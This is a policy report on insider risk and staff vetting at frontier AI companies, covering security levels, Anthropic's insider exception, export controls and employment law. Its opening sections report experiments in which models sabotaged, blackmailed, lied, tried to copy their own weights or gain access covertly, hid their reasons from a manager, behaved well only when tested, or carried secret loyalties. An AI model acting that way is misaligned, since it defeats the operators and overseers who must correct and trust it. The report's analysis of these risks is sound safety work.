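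However, copies of a model do not make independent decisions as people do. An instruction that gets one copy to help will probably work on a thousand, so in the formula above they count as closer to one person. A plotter can also reword a request until it works, because a model normally keeps no memory of the conversation, whereas an engineer who turns down a criminal request will remember it and may tell someone. A plotter who controls the training can remove the refusals altogether. For testing, companies already make versions without the usual safeguards.

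A model may also resist its operators for bad reasons. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* lists behaviour that researchers have seen in experiments, including sabotage, blackmail, lying, and attempts by models to copy their own weights elsewhere or covertly gain more access. The list also includes whistleblowing, because a model that secretly reported its operator could be leaking classified information. Whether such a report is a fault or a safeguard depends on whether the operator was doing something wrong, and a model that sees only part of the situation may misjudge that. Martin and Mercer mention an experiment in which a model acted on an illegal share tip despite knowing that the company disapproved, then hid its reasons from its manager.

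A model with a secret loyalty could refuse unlawful orders from everyone except the party it secretly served, so its refusals would offer no protection against that party. Martin and Mercer cite research in which models trained to behave badly from a certain date remained somewhat deceptive after further training meant to remove the deception.

Personnel security has barely started to deal with AI systems as insiders. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* points out that most US rules define an insider as a person, even though models now work on classified military networks and a Pentagon AI platform has more than 1.3 million users. It recommends testing models under hostile conditions before giving them access, monitoring them continuously, and limiting the damage they could do if testing and monitoring both fail. It calls the risk they pose "functionally indistinguishable" from that posed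 by people, which overstates the similarity. An employer can put the same model through ten thousand staged temptations, far more than a human recruit would tolerate, although a model that recognises a test may behave well only during it. A model also has no personal history to investigate, and the same faulty disposition could be present in every copy.

An AI that refuses unlawful orders is worth having, but only in addition to staff who can also refuse them. There is more reason to rely on it if outsiders can inspect how the company trained it, because otherwise the person it is supposed to resist may have decided which orders it refuses.

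### Hiring people who would object

An employer worried about leaks will prefer applicants who keep secrets and follow instructions. This probably reduces some insider risk, since an obedient engineer is less likely to publish a model's weights because of a private conviction. But if screening for obedience also lowered the chance that each employee would object to a criminal order from 5% to 1%, the chance that anyone in a project of 20 people objected would fall from 64% to 18%. Resignations can have the same effect if the people most likely to object leave first.

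It is hard to tell a future whistleblower from a future leaker in an interview. A candidate who says she would never act against the company's wishes is implying that she would not report its chief executive, even though her answer sounds safe. One who says she would act against them under some circumstances might be either.

It helps to ask job candidates what they would do if the company's leaders tried to misuse a model, and whom they would tell. Someone who would refuse an order, raise it internally and then go to a regulator provides most of the same check on leaders as someone who would post the model's weights online, with much less danger. But candidates can rehearse that answer, and executives who intend to misuse a model have a strong incentive to hire people who would answer differently.

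## How AI companies screen and restrict their staff

Frontier AI companies describe their locks, approvals and logs in some detail, but they publish very little about how they vet staff. Most of what is known about vetting comes from newspaper reports, often based on anonymous sources.

### What the companies and their staff report

Anthropic told the Financial Times in November 2026 that it has strict personnel vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring, as Constantin reports. "Strict" could mean something close to a government clearance or only an ordinary commercial check. Delaney and colleagues want companies to give regulators a summary of the checks they run for high-risk jobs, the number of people they have flagged and any security rules that staff have broken. They propose keeping this information confidential because it could help a malicious insider, so the public may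 never be able to compare companies' vetting.

Senior appointments are easier to confirm. OpenAI appointed Paul Nakasone, a former director of the National Security Agency, to its board in June 2024. In August 2025 it made Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, its head of corporate security. Anthropic's national security advisory council includes David Cohen, a former deputy director of the CIA. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI has advertised for an investigator with counter-intelligence skills, and that most such jobs at AI companies pay between $200,000 and $500,000. These appointments show that the companies take spying seriously, but not how well they deal with it.

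Other details come from people familiar with the companies' plans. According to the Financial Times, OpenAI has recruited from the CIA and closes off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces". Anthropic has hired from US intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs, which involve watching its own staff. Meta's Superintelligence Lab has a building that other employees cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

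Unnamed sources also described OpenAI's staff training to the Wall Street Journal, in an article that Mint carried. The company tells employees not to wear its logo outside the office, to fit privacy screens to their laptops on public transport, and to wipe whiteboards in case a spy has recruited one of the cleaners. It warns them about seduction with the story of a US diplomat in Russia. Spies sent a woman to his hotel room with champagne, then another woman when he declined, and then a young man. Staff at Anthropic and Google have received similar warnings about spies. OpenAI confirmed only that it has a security team with experience in insider risk and related fields.

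This kind of training costs little and may help employees who are careless or whom a spy approaches after they join. Nobody has published evidence of how well it works at AI companies.

AI companies' own vetting often covers only their employees. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a disclosure in Anthropic's risk report of August 2026. From May 2025 to April 2026, about 50,000 people on the platforms that collect human feedback could use models without the filters meant to block help with biological weapons. Outside vendors vetted them. At the illustrative rate used earlier, one in a thousand, about 50 of them would have been malicious. The people on these platforms could not copy the weights, as far as anyone has reported, but they could use a version of the models that the company would not give to the public.

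### Former staff on security at OpenAI

In November 2026, five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that employees had been warning the company about its security since before it released ChatGPT in late 2022. According to the report, carried by NDTV, the warnings reached senior executives and the board, and some of the employees who raised them concluded that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security.

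Their main complaint was that too many people had access to too much information. The company had left its shared code open to many employees and kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack. The size and complexity of the shared code may once have deterred thieves, but an AI agent can now search it for them. Three people also said that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including the isolated environments where researchers test new models.

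In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote a memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab". He feared that China could infiltrate the company and study its technology. Later that year, after an outsider had broken in and taken details of GPT-4, he gave the memo to some board members. OpenAI says the intruder reached only Slack channels open to the whole company.

OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states. It also said it had restricted access to sensitive work and now regularly reviews its internal tools. One of the unnamed sources said a senior executive had moved a quarter of the production engineers to security work in August 2026.

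The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the former staff mostly describe the past, and one of the sources agrees that OpenAI has since restricted access to sensitive work. They still disagree about whether managers ignored the warnings. Five former employees described similar problems, which makes their claims more credible, although unnamed former employees may hold grudges. The number of engineers moved also suggests that there was a good deal to fix. Will DePue, a researcher who left in April 2026, wrote under his own name that competition is so tense that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

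Wide access also makes screening harder. If everyone who can read the code can learn the company's main secrets, the company has to vet all of them as carefully as it would vet the few people who handle the weights.

### Interviews about values

Anthropic gives candidates a culture interview as well as technical ones. Most public descriptions of it come from candidates, who mention questions about their reasons for wanting the job, their views on the risks of AI, and times when their conscience conflicted with what an employer wanted. Google has long assessed applicants for "Googleyness", a loose set of qualities such as working well with others and coping with uncertainty. This tests whether someone will be a good colleague and has little to do with whether they would misuse a model.

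No company appears to have published evidence that people who do well in these interviews behave better afterwards. Anthropic could test this by comparing interview scores with later breaches of its security rules, but it would learn nothing about the people it had rejected.

The interview may do more to shape the workforce than to catch malevolent applicants. It may put off people who find its questions tiresome and attract those who care about the subject. Such a workforce may be more willing to refuse a dangerous order. But a spy can learn to express the same worries, and an interviewer who rewards agreement with the company's outlook may end up selecting for loyalty to its leaders.

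### What RAND's security levels ask of staff

RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights sorts attackers into five classes by their skill, time and money, and defines five matching security levels. It is the most widely used standard for judging security at AI companies. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends the levels to the techniques and know-how that make models better.

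Know-how is harder to protect than weights. Weights are very large files that a company can keep on a few servers, and RAND's level 2 already forbids storing them on laptops. An algorithmic insight might be a single sentence about the order in which to show a model its training examples. Someone could repeat it in a bar, or a visitor could read it off a screen. The experts Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted worried most about leaks through people, and judged that even an amateur could exploit some weaknesses, such as former employees who talk.

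| Level | Attacker it is meant to stop | Personnel measures added | Compartmentalisation added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | None specific to know-how | None |
| 2 | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Security training, exit procedures, protection for whistleblowers | Teams share sensitive research only with those who need it |
| 3 | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; also insiders | Screening of new recruits, spot checks, software that looks for unusual behaviour | Named compartments with access lists and separate confidentiality agreements |
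| 4 | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with a state's help | Surveillance for insider risk, travel rules, reporting of relationships, compulsory holidays | Encryption between compartments; two people needed for the most sensitive material |
| 5 | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, with a state's help | Security clearance or an equivalent, no remote work, possibly living quarters on site | Nobody works in more than one top compartment |

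The table lists only the measures that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add at each level. To reach a level, a company must also take the measures for the levels below it and protect its model weights to a suitable standard. The compulsory holidays at level 4 can help catch misconduct, since a fraud that needs daily attention may come to light when someone else does the job for two weeks.

Insiders first count as a threat at level 3, where screening new recruits to protect know-how also becomes necessary. Compartmentalisation starts earlier and provides more of the protection at the higher levels. At level 4, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues assume that a foreign state might succeed in placing an employee, and they try to limit that person to one part of the company's secrets. They consider clearances a more direct but imperfect defence against planted employees.

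Suppose a company has made three discoveries, about filtering data, the design of the model and its final training. At level 2, the teams stop posting details where everyone can read them. At level 3, each discovery gets a code name and a list of people who may know about it. At level 4, even an administrator for one project cannot open another's files, and at level 5 nobody may work on more than one of the three. That would make a spy's job much harder, but it would also stop a researcher from noticing that the new design works only with the filtered data. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge that AI researchers often need to combine ideas in this way.

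The SL5 Task Force, which is developing a standard for the highest security level, favours graduated vetting, with deeper checks for more sensitive access. This avoids putting thousands of people through an investigation that only a few of their jobs justify. The grades can be hard to set, though, because a cleaner, for example, needs no computer access but can still read sensitive information on a whiteboard.

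Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think that frontier companies can start on the first three levels now. Levels 4 and 5 would change how a company works, take years to prepare and perhaps need government help. Their experts disagreed about whether these changes are worthwhile. Those from ordinary cybersecurity questioned the need for soundproof rooms and shielded buildings, while those from intelligence agencies mostly thought them essential. Each group may overrate the defences it knows best. The levels are based mainly on such judgements, because nobody has tested whole companies at different levels against real attackers.

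### Anthropic's exception for insiders

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules it wrote for itself, requires stronger safeguards for more dangerous models. AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3, covers models that could give significant help to someone making chemical or biological weapons. (ASL-3 and RAND's level 3 belong to different scales.)

In its risk report of February 2026, Anthropic stated that its ASL-3 protections do not cover "sophisticated insiders", which it defines as anyone who has continuing access to systems that process model weights or who can ask for temporary access. Because the definition depends on access rather than training in espionage, it includes a junior engineer with the right permissions but probably not a former intelligence officer in the sales department. Anthropic wrote that stopping such insiders would take "security investments beyond what we've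 currently achieved". The protections also do not cover states that specifically target the company, or about ten other groups with comparable resources.

Until 14 May 2025, the exception covered only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning people working for a foreign government. Anthropic extended it that day to all sophisticated insiders, a change it describes as minor in its public log (Anthropic, 2026). Eight days later, it announced that it was using ASL-3 protections for the first time. Its accompanying report presented the security measures as a defence against non-state attackers.

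Critics thought the change was much bigger than that. Anthropic had not disclosed how many employees could get this access, and it might be a large share of the technical staff. Hackers often break in by taking over an employee's account, so a company that cannot stop its own engineers may also struggle to stop a criminal gang. The timing also suggested to the critics that Anthropic had lowered the standard after finding that it could not meet it. They conceded that there were innocent explanations. For example, the company might have met the old standard with temporary measures that were too expensive to keep.

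Anthropic argued that theft adds little to the risk of amateurs using a model to make weapons, and that the dangers of a model able to do a junior researcher's job do not depend on theft. The critics replied that thieves will want such models for other reasons, and that a stolen model could spread widely or speed up a less careful developer's research.

A company can treat misuse of the weights by an authorised person as a serious breach without promising to prevent it, so readers who took the exception to mean that Anthropic would not mind such misuse seem to have been wrong. It is less clear whether "systems that process model weights" includes the data centres of cloud providers. If it does, the exception also covers people whom Anthropic neither hires nor vets.

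Outsiders cannot judge how much the change mattered without knowing how many people it covers. This is a good reason for Delaney and colleagues' proposal that companies tell regulators how many staff and contractors have each type of access. Anthropic deserves some credit for admitting the gap publicly, which allows others to criticise it.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in February 2026 opens with recommendations for the whole industry. According to thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, these include protecting models from insiders, including the chief executive, and refer to RAND's level 4. Anthropic admitted in the same month that it could not meet this standard itself. That is consistent if the recommendation describes what all companies should do together, but it does not include a date by which Anthropic will meet the standard.

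In October 2024 the company published non-binding plans for clearance levels, compartments, a programme to encourage staff to report insider risks, fake model weights as bait for thieves, and regular sweeps for listening devices. None of these appear in its February 2026 list of notable controls, but that list covers only some of the company's measures and leaves out parts for safety reasons. The list includes a rule that a second employee must approve access to model weights. Staff with high-level permissions also have to log in again every hour, and the network limits how fast data can leave.

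### Choosing people or limiting what they can do

Companies can try to hire people who will not misuse their access, or arrange the work so that misuse is difficult whoever they hire. Most do both, but the measures stop different insiders and have different drawbacks.

| Measure | Whom it stops best | Whom it misses | Cost in speed | Cost in recruitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background checks | Applicants with false identities, hidden debts or undeclared ties | People with clean records; anyone who turns later | Recruits start days or months late | Some good applicants will not wait or accept the intrusion |
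| Values interviews | People who are open about dangerous convictions | Prepared liars; careless people | An hour or so for each candidate | May put off people who do not share the company's outlook |
| Limiting access | Everyone who does not get access | The few who do; leaders who can change the rules | Researchers wait for information or repeat work | Less appealing to people used to open research |
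| Two-person approval | Anyone acting alone, including careless people | Pairs who collude; anyone relying on memory | A delay for each sensitive act | Small |
| Logging and monitoring | People who copy files or search for odd things | Misuse that looks like normal work | Small for researchers; analysts need time | Some people dislike surveillance |

Limiting access, requiring approval and keeping logs work without anyone guessing a person's motive. An engineer needs a second person's approval to copy the weights, whether they want money, are acting under threat or have misread the instructions. These measures also apply to people who change after joining, who make up most of the known cases in other fields.

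Requiring a second person's approval helps only if that person pays attention. Anthropic's staff can review commands before Claude Code, its programming tool, runs them. The company found that this review seemed weak even against simple tricks, probably because nearly all the commands are harmless and people stop looking closely. Engineers who approve their colleagues' requests all day may become careless in the same way. If each approver catches a malicious request only half the time, requiring approval from five people instead of one cuts a theft's chance of success from 50% to about 3%, provided that their mistakes are independent.

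Each approval takes time, though. If 200 engineers each make three requests a week and an approver spends ten minutes on each, the rule takes 100 hours a week, or two and a half full-time jobs. The delay may matter more than the hours, since an engineer whose experiment fails at midnight may have to wait until morning for someone to approve the repair. A company can reduce both by applying the rule only to acts such as copying weights or changing the final stage of training.

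Logging takes less of researchers' time, but it mostly helps after the event. Google had records of Linwei Ding's uploads for months before anyone looked at them. Privacy concerns also limit logging. In February 2026 a small minority of Anthropic's employees had opted out of the automated monitoring of Claude Code, for example because they used it with customers' data. The monitoring is mainly meant to catch misbehaviour by the AI, but it could also have recorded what a malicious employee asked the AI to do.

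These restrictions protect model weights much better than know-how. Copying a two-terabyte model over a connection limited to 10 megabits a second would take more than 18 days, which gives the security team a good chance of noticing. A researcher can remember a useful idea and take it home without anyone's approval or any record in a log, so a company can only limit who learns the idea and choose those people carefully. Selection therefore matters more for protecting know-how, even though it works no better there than elsewhere.

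Thorough vetting costs less when fewer people have access, so it is better to cut access first and then vet the people who still have it.

Screening users should not become an excuse for not monitoring them. Anthropic makes a version of its model for US national security work. Its users must have at least a Secret clearance and work on approved government networks, but in February 2026 the company did not monitor how they used it. The government may keep its own records, and it has good reasons not to share secret work with a supplier. But some of the most damaging American spies had clearances, and nobody can tell from a clearance what its holder is asking a model to do today.

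None of these measures binds a chief executive who can change them. Kathy Lavinder, who recruits corporate security staff, told Reuters that "security teams don't have a veto" over executives. A two-person rule can restrain a leader only if the leader cannot dismiss the second person or pick a more agreeable one.

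## What governments require, offer and forbid

US law does not require frontier AI companies to vet their staff, except those who work on government contracts that demand it. But in June 2026 the government offered to help companies with background checks, and about a week later it cut off one company's foreign employees from that company's own models. Employment law forbids some of the tests a company might want to use.

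### June 2026

In early June 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which is mainly about getting the armed forces and intelligence agencies to use more AI. One paragraph gives several departments and agencies, including the Pentagon and the National Security Agency, 120 days to form security partnerships with willing AI companies. The government's help could include sharing intelligence about threats, running joint security tests and "assisting with personnel vetting".

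Those four words are all the memorandum offers on vetting. Trump did not specify which employees the agencies would check, what they would look for or who would make the final decision. The memorandum also gives nobody outside the government an enforceable right, so a company cannot use it to demand help with vetting, and an employee the agencies distrust cannot use it to appeal.

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, ordering it to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order covered foreigners anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, says that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the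 restrictions were necessary.

Lutnick seems to have acted because of concerns about Anthropic's safeguards, not because he suspected its staff. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Amazon had raised concerns that people could get around the safeguards, and the administration thought Anthropic had not taken this seriously. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic called the flaws that the workaround had exposed minor and said that other public models could find them too. Either way, a ban on foreigners was an odd remedy, since an American criminal could use the same workaround. Lutnick was using export law, which treats people differently by nationality, so foreign employees lost access over a problem they had nothing to do with.

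Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it disabled both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for all its customers. On 26 June Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign employees, along with a list of approved organisations and their foreign staff, from the licence requirement for Mythos 5 only. For the next four days, Anthropic's foreign employees still needed a licence to use Fable 5, the model meant for the general public.

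On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. None of these conditions concerns staff vetting. Lutnick said he could bring the restrictions back if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises.

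The order's legal basis was new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, points out that the department had never before treated a model itself, rather than its weights or code, as controlled technology. It had also advised companies three times between 2009 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought it had none. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

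Critics also objected to how the government had reached its decision. Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem*, quotes Chris Wysopal, co-founder of the security company Veracode, complaining that there was "nothing open and public" about it. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the controls and that no such review was required, according to S&P Global (2026). Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes "recurring flip-flopping" in how the government controls frontier AI.

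No general rule on foreign staff at AI companies seems to have followed by December 2026. Just Security cites a report that officials had discussed barring foreign employees from frontier models, and that industry objections kept the idea out of an executive order in June. A rule of 16 November covers computing power rather than employees. It requires overseas data centres that serve companies in countries such as China and Russia to identify who uses their advanced American chips, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026).

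The government still faces some pressure to adopt a stricter policy. Mint's *AI national security threat* reports that in November Amy Kremer, chair of the campaign group Humans First, said the government does too little to oversee foreign nationals at AI companies. She argued that a spy could do damage just by learning what a company is working on and who its partners are. That is true, but an American employee could pass on the same information.

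### How the deemed-export rule works

Lutnick's letter relied partly on a much older idea, the deemed export. Under US law, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the country counts as exporting it to that person's country. An employer has to work through several questions:

1. *Is the information controlled?* The rules cover technology and source code connected with items on government lists, such as some advanced chips. Published research is exempt.
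2. *Would the employee receive it?* Reading a design or hearing a colleague explain it is enough.
3. *Is the employee a foreign person?* US citizens, permanent residents, and people with refugee status or asylum do not count as foreign.
4. *Does that technology need a licence for the employee's country?* The answer may be no for a Dutch engineer and yes for a Chinese one.
5. *Does an exception apply?* If not, the employer must apply for a licence and keep the employee away from the technology until it arrives.

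If an engineer explains a controlled chip design at a whiteboard to two colleagues on work visas, one Dutch and one Chinese, the company may have broken the law by sharing it with one of them but not the other. The colleagues' character and conduct make no difference at this stage.

Many people pass the third question. Mint reports that Abdulrahman Alfozan, the Saudi engineer accused of hiding a recorder at OpenAI, is a lawful permanent resident of the United States. He would therefore not have counted as a foreign person, and a company that relied on this rule to find risky employees would not have checked him.

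The rule is also hard to apply to AI. A chip company can list which drawings are controlled, but a model writes new text whenever someone asks it a question. Khawam and Schnabel argue in their Just Security article that some of a model's answers can themselves be controlled technology. An employee who tests whether an unreleased model can help design a chemical weapon might receive controlled information in its reply. It is also unsettled whether export controls cover a model's weights. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that put the weights of some advanced models under export control, but the Trump administration decided not to enforce it.

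### What a technology control plan contains

Companies that handle controlled technology usually write a technology control plan, which sets out who may use the technology and under what conditions. Defence contractors, chip makers and universities have used such plans for decades. The Commerce Department looks for six elements: management commitment, physical security, information security, staff screening, training and self-evaluation.

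An AI company might begin by making one executive responsible for the plan and listing the work that could expose people to controlled information. The list would include testing whether a model can help with weapons, but not designing the public website. The company would then decide which jobs involve the listed work and screen the people who hold them.

Next, the company would separate the sensitive work from everything else. Weapons tests might take place in a locked room, on accounts that only approved staff can open. Companies outside AI log who opens which file, but Khawam and Schnabel want AI companies to log what staff ask internal models and what the models answer, because the controlled information may not exist until someone asks for it. The company would also train staff to recognise answers that contain controlled information, and check regularly that staff follow the plan.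 If there is a violation, the company could use the logs to help report it to the government.

Most of these measures would also help against a malicious American. For example, a log of questions to an unreleased model is equally useful whatever the user's nationality. But the screening in these plans normally covers only foreign employees, because only they can cause a deemed export.

### Three employees with different access

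Khawam and Schnabel propose that the depth of vetting depend on how much harm an employee's access could do. Three imaginary employees at one company show how this might work.

The company is hiring an Indian designer to work on its billing pages, where she will have no access to unreleased models. It checks her immigration status and looks for her name on the government's lists of restricted people. If neither check finds a problem, she starts work, and nobody asks about her family or savings.

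A French engineer who can copy model weights faces the deepest check, which is based on the guidelines for government security clearances and covers foreign influence, foreign preference and financial vulnerability. He fills in a detailed questionnaire, and the company continues to check him after he starts. If his work involves controlled technology, the company may not have to apply for a licence, because there are exceptions for nationals of partner countries.

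A Chinese researcher applies to test whether unreleased models can help with biological weapons. She faces a middle level of vetting, which looks for "substantive contacts" with certain countries, a term from the rules on arms exports. These contacts include regular travel, business or financial ties, and continuing contact with a country's agents or nationals. She has some of them because she flies to Shanghai every year to see her parents. The category covers both family visits and a paid post at a state laboratory, though an investigator should be able to tell them apart.

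Even if the company decides that it trusts her, it has to apply for a licence for her alone, because no licence exception like the one that helps the French engineer covers Chinese nationals. It has to send in her CV and keep her off controlled work while it waits. The government may grant the licence, with conditions. But the model might also produce information that falls under the stricter rules on arms exports, where the policy is to refuse licences for Chinese nationals, and the company cannot always know in advance whether it will. Khawam and Schnabel think the company would probably have to keep her out of weapons tests altogether. She could still use the model for other work, such as measuring how well it writes software.

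She may therefore pass every check of her conduct and still lose the job because of her nationality. Khawam and Schnabel want contacts and conduct to decide most cases, but they accept that under current law nationality would decide hers. Their plan would exclude her from only a few tests and leave her access to the rest of the company's work. Under the order of 12 June, she would have lost access to both models whatever she used them for.

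Their proposal is better than a ban, but it is designed to stop technology from reaching foreign countries, so it might not require any check on an American who could copy the weights. A company worried about misuse should apply the same three levels to everyone with that access.

### The case for government-backed background checks

Neither the deemed-export rule nor a control plan gives a company information that only the government has. Gekker and colleagues propose in *AI Security Priorities* that the government adapt its clearance system for AI companies. In the full version, the government would clear a company's premises as well as its people. A lighter version would use parts of the process, such as a check for links to foreign intelligence services, without granting anyone a formal clearance.

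Commercial checks have gaps, and a company without cleared staff also cannot see classified warnings about who is trying to infiltrate it, or bid for classified work. Access to those warnings and contracts is a reason to have cleared staff even if vetting cannot identify bad people. For example, if an intelligence agency knows that a foreign service is using a certain recruitment firm as a front, it may be unable to tell the company unless someone there has a clearance.

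Their examples support the proposal less well. In one, North Koreans used stolen identities and AI-generated pictures to get remote IT jobs in the United States. Ordinary identity checks should stop most of them, without any investigation of their debts or medical history. The other is Linwei Ding, who began taking Google's files years after he joined. Gekker and colleagues also describe the theft as benefiting China, but a judge threw out Ding's espionage convictions the month after their paper appeared.

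The paper's ranking reflects expert support for adapting background checks in general, but the experts did not necessarily agree with each part of this plan. A workshop of 14 people scored which areas mattered, and seven other experts judged how difficult each would be. Individual authors then wrote the proposals from their own knowledge.

The government could probably help most by checking names for AI companies, which is also one of the simplest things it could do. A company would send the names of the few dozen people who can copy model weights, and intelligence agencies would compare them with what they already know about foreign spies. Nobody would have to take a polygraph or list every country they had visited. The check would be only as good as the agencies' files, and a new recruit to a foreign service might not be in them.

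### Delay, secrecy and control over hiring

Fuller checks take time. To illustrate, if a company hired 100 people a year for sensitive jobs and each waited three months for clearance, it would lose 25 person-years of work annually. It could give them other work in the meantime, but the best candidates might accept an offer elsewhere. A short deadline for each decision would help, as would limiting the checks to the most sensitive jobs.

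Secrecy is harder to deal with. Khawam and Schnabel suggest that the government keep sensitive intelligence to itself and send the company only a recommendation about access. This would protect the government's sources, but neither the employee nor the employer would know what the evidence was. If the agencies had mistaken the employee for someone with the same name, nobody outside the government could correct the error.

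When the government refuses someone an ordinary clearance, it normally gives them a written explanation, as full as secrecy allows, and they can appeal within the system. Courts seldom review the decision, since the Supreme Court ruled in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) that such judgements belong to the executive. NSPM-11 does not give private employees even these protections. Any scheme that can end someone's career at an AI company should at least offer an appeal to an official who can see the full evidence and took no part in the original decision.

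The most serious objection is that a government could use vetting to control private companies. The Trump administration has already been in open conflict with Anthropic. Roytburg reports that after the June order, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, posted that his department had kicked the company out "forever" three months earlier. An administration that could approve or reject a company's engineers could put pressure on it less openly. If the company turned down a military contract, the administration could delay its checks and blame the backlog.

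The government could also reject people for their opinions, the danger that Oppenheimer's case illustrates. If the evidence were secret, an engineer who had signed a letter against military AI might never learn the real reason. No evidence shows that this has happened at an AI company, and NSPM-11 offers help only to companies that want it. But companies that depend on government contracts may find it hard to refuse. It would be safer if the company made the final decision and an independent body regularly published how many people the government had advised each company against.

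### What US employers may not ask or test

Without government help, a company has to rely on its own checks, which employment law limits.

The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from giving lie-detector tests to applicants or staff, or even suggesting one. It covers devices that measure stress in the voice as well as polygraphs. The Act makes an exception for investigations of specific losses, including those from industrial espionage and sabotage. A company whose model weights had been copied could ask an employee to take a polygraph test if that person had access to the weights and the company had reasonable grounds for suspicion. It could not dismiss the employee merely for refusing. The government can test its own staff and those of some defence and intelligence contractors, so a company's engineers could face polygraphs if they moved to secret government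 work.

The federal ban does not cover written integrity tests, but a broader Massachusetts law covers written examinations meant to judge honesty. In 2024 a federal judge allowed a claim under that law against the pharmacy chain CVS to go ahead, over video interviews scored by AI. Companies that buy software to judge character from recorded interviews may therefore face legal trouble as well as doubts about the software's accuracy.

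The Americans with Disabilities Act restricts psychological tests that count as medical examinations. An employer may not give a medical examination before making a job offer. After the offer, it may do so if everyone entering the same kind of job is examined. Once people have started work, any examination must be related to the job and necessary for the business.

In *Karraker v. Rent-A-Center* (2005), a federal appeals court ruled that a test given to employees seeking promotion counted as medical. The company, which rents out furniture and appliances, required them to answer 502 questions from the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, which psychologists use to help diagnose mental illness. The company argued that it was measuring only personality, but the court found that the test was designed at least partly to reveal mental illness and could hurt the prospects of people with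 a mental illness.

Under this reasoning, an ordinary integrity test or a questionnaire about whether it pays to flatter important people would probably not count as medical. The Psychopathy Checklist might, and a brain scan almost certainly would. A company would therefore find it especially hard to give existing staff the tests that Althaus and Baumann hoped would be hardest to fake. The company could argue that access to model weights makes the tests necessary. Courts have let police forces order psychological examinations of officers whose behaviour raised concerns, but examining every engineer would be harder to justify.

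US law limits how a company can use nationality in hiring. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids discrimination by national origin, so a company may not reject an American citizen because he was born in China. Immigration law forbids employers to prefer citizens over most permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum, unless another law or a government contract requires it. People on temporary visas don't have the same protection. A company might therefore lawfully refuse to hire anyone on a temporary visa for a certain job, but it could not refuse only Chinese visa holders.

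Export controls do not exempt companies from anti-discrimination law. They may require a company to get a licence before it shows someone a design, but they do not govern whom it hires. In 2023 General Motors paid $365,000 to settle a Justice Department claim that its export-control checks had discriminated against non-citizens. The Civil Rights Act has a narrow exception for jobs that need a federal security clearance, but it does not cover clearance systems that companies create themselves.

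California, where most frontier AI companies have their headquarters, has stricter background-check rules. Under its Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act, an employer that pays an outside firm to investigate someone's character or way of life must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry, get written permission, and let the person ask for a copy of the report. According to Just Security, Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate that these rules can prevent checks for foreign influence, because an employer should not show a candidate a counter-intelligence assessment.

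A spy who read such a report would learn what investigators knew about him. But the report may be wrong, and a candidate who never sees it cannot correct mistakes, such as confusing her with a Chinese company director who has the same name. Khawam and Schnabel suggest that Congress override only the procedural rules, and only for defined sensitive jobs. Congress could also protect candidates by letting an independent reviewer read the parts that candidates cannot see.

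Employers have more freedom to ask about values, if the questions relate to the job. These laws don't stop an interviewer from asking what a candidate would do if a manager told her to hide a test result. Questions about religion or party politics are riskier, since federal law forbids religious discrimination and California forbids employers to control their employees' political activities. In 1991 a California appeals court ruled against Target's owner, which had asked applicants for security jobs about their religious beliefs and sex lives as part of a psychological test. The ruling does not bind other courts, because the parties settled before the state's highest court could decide the case.

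### Europe, Britain and China

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, includes background checks for employees and contractors who can read or change unreleased model weights, or might reasonably gain that access. It also recommends training staff about insider threats, isolating models from other systems and inspecting training data for tampering. Signing the code is voluntary, but it is one way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed, and Meta refused.

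The code is better aimed than the American export rules in one respect, because it requires the same check for a French citizen and a Chinese citizen with the same access. It also covers contractors. But it doesn't specify what a background check should include, and European data-protection law restricts the use of criminal records. A company could satisfy the code by checking little more than identity and past employment.

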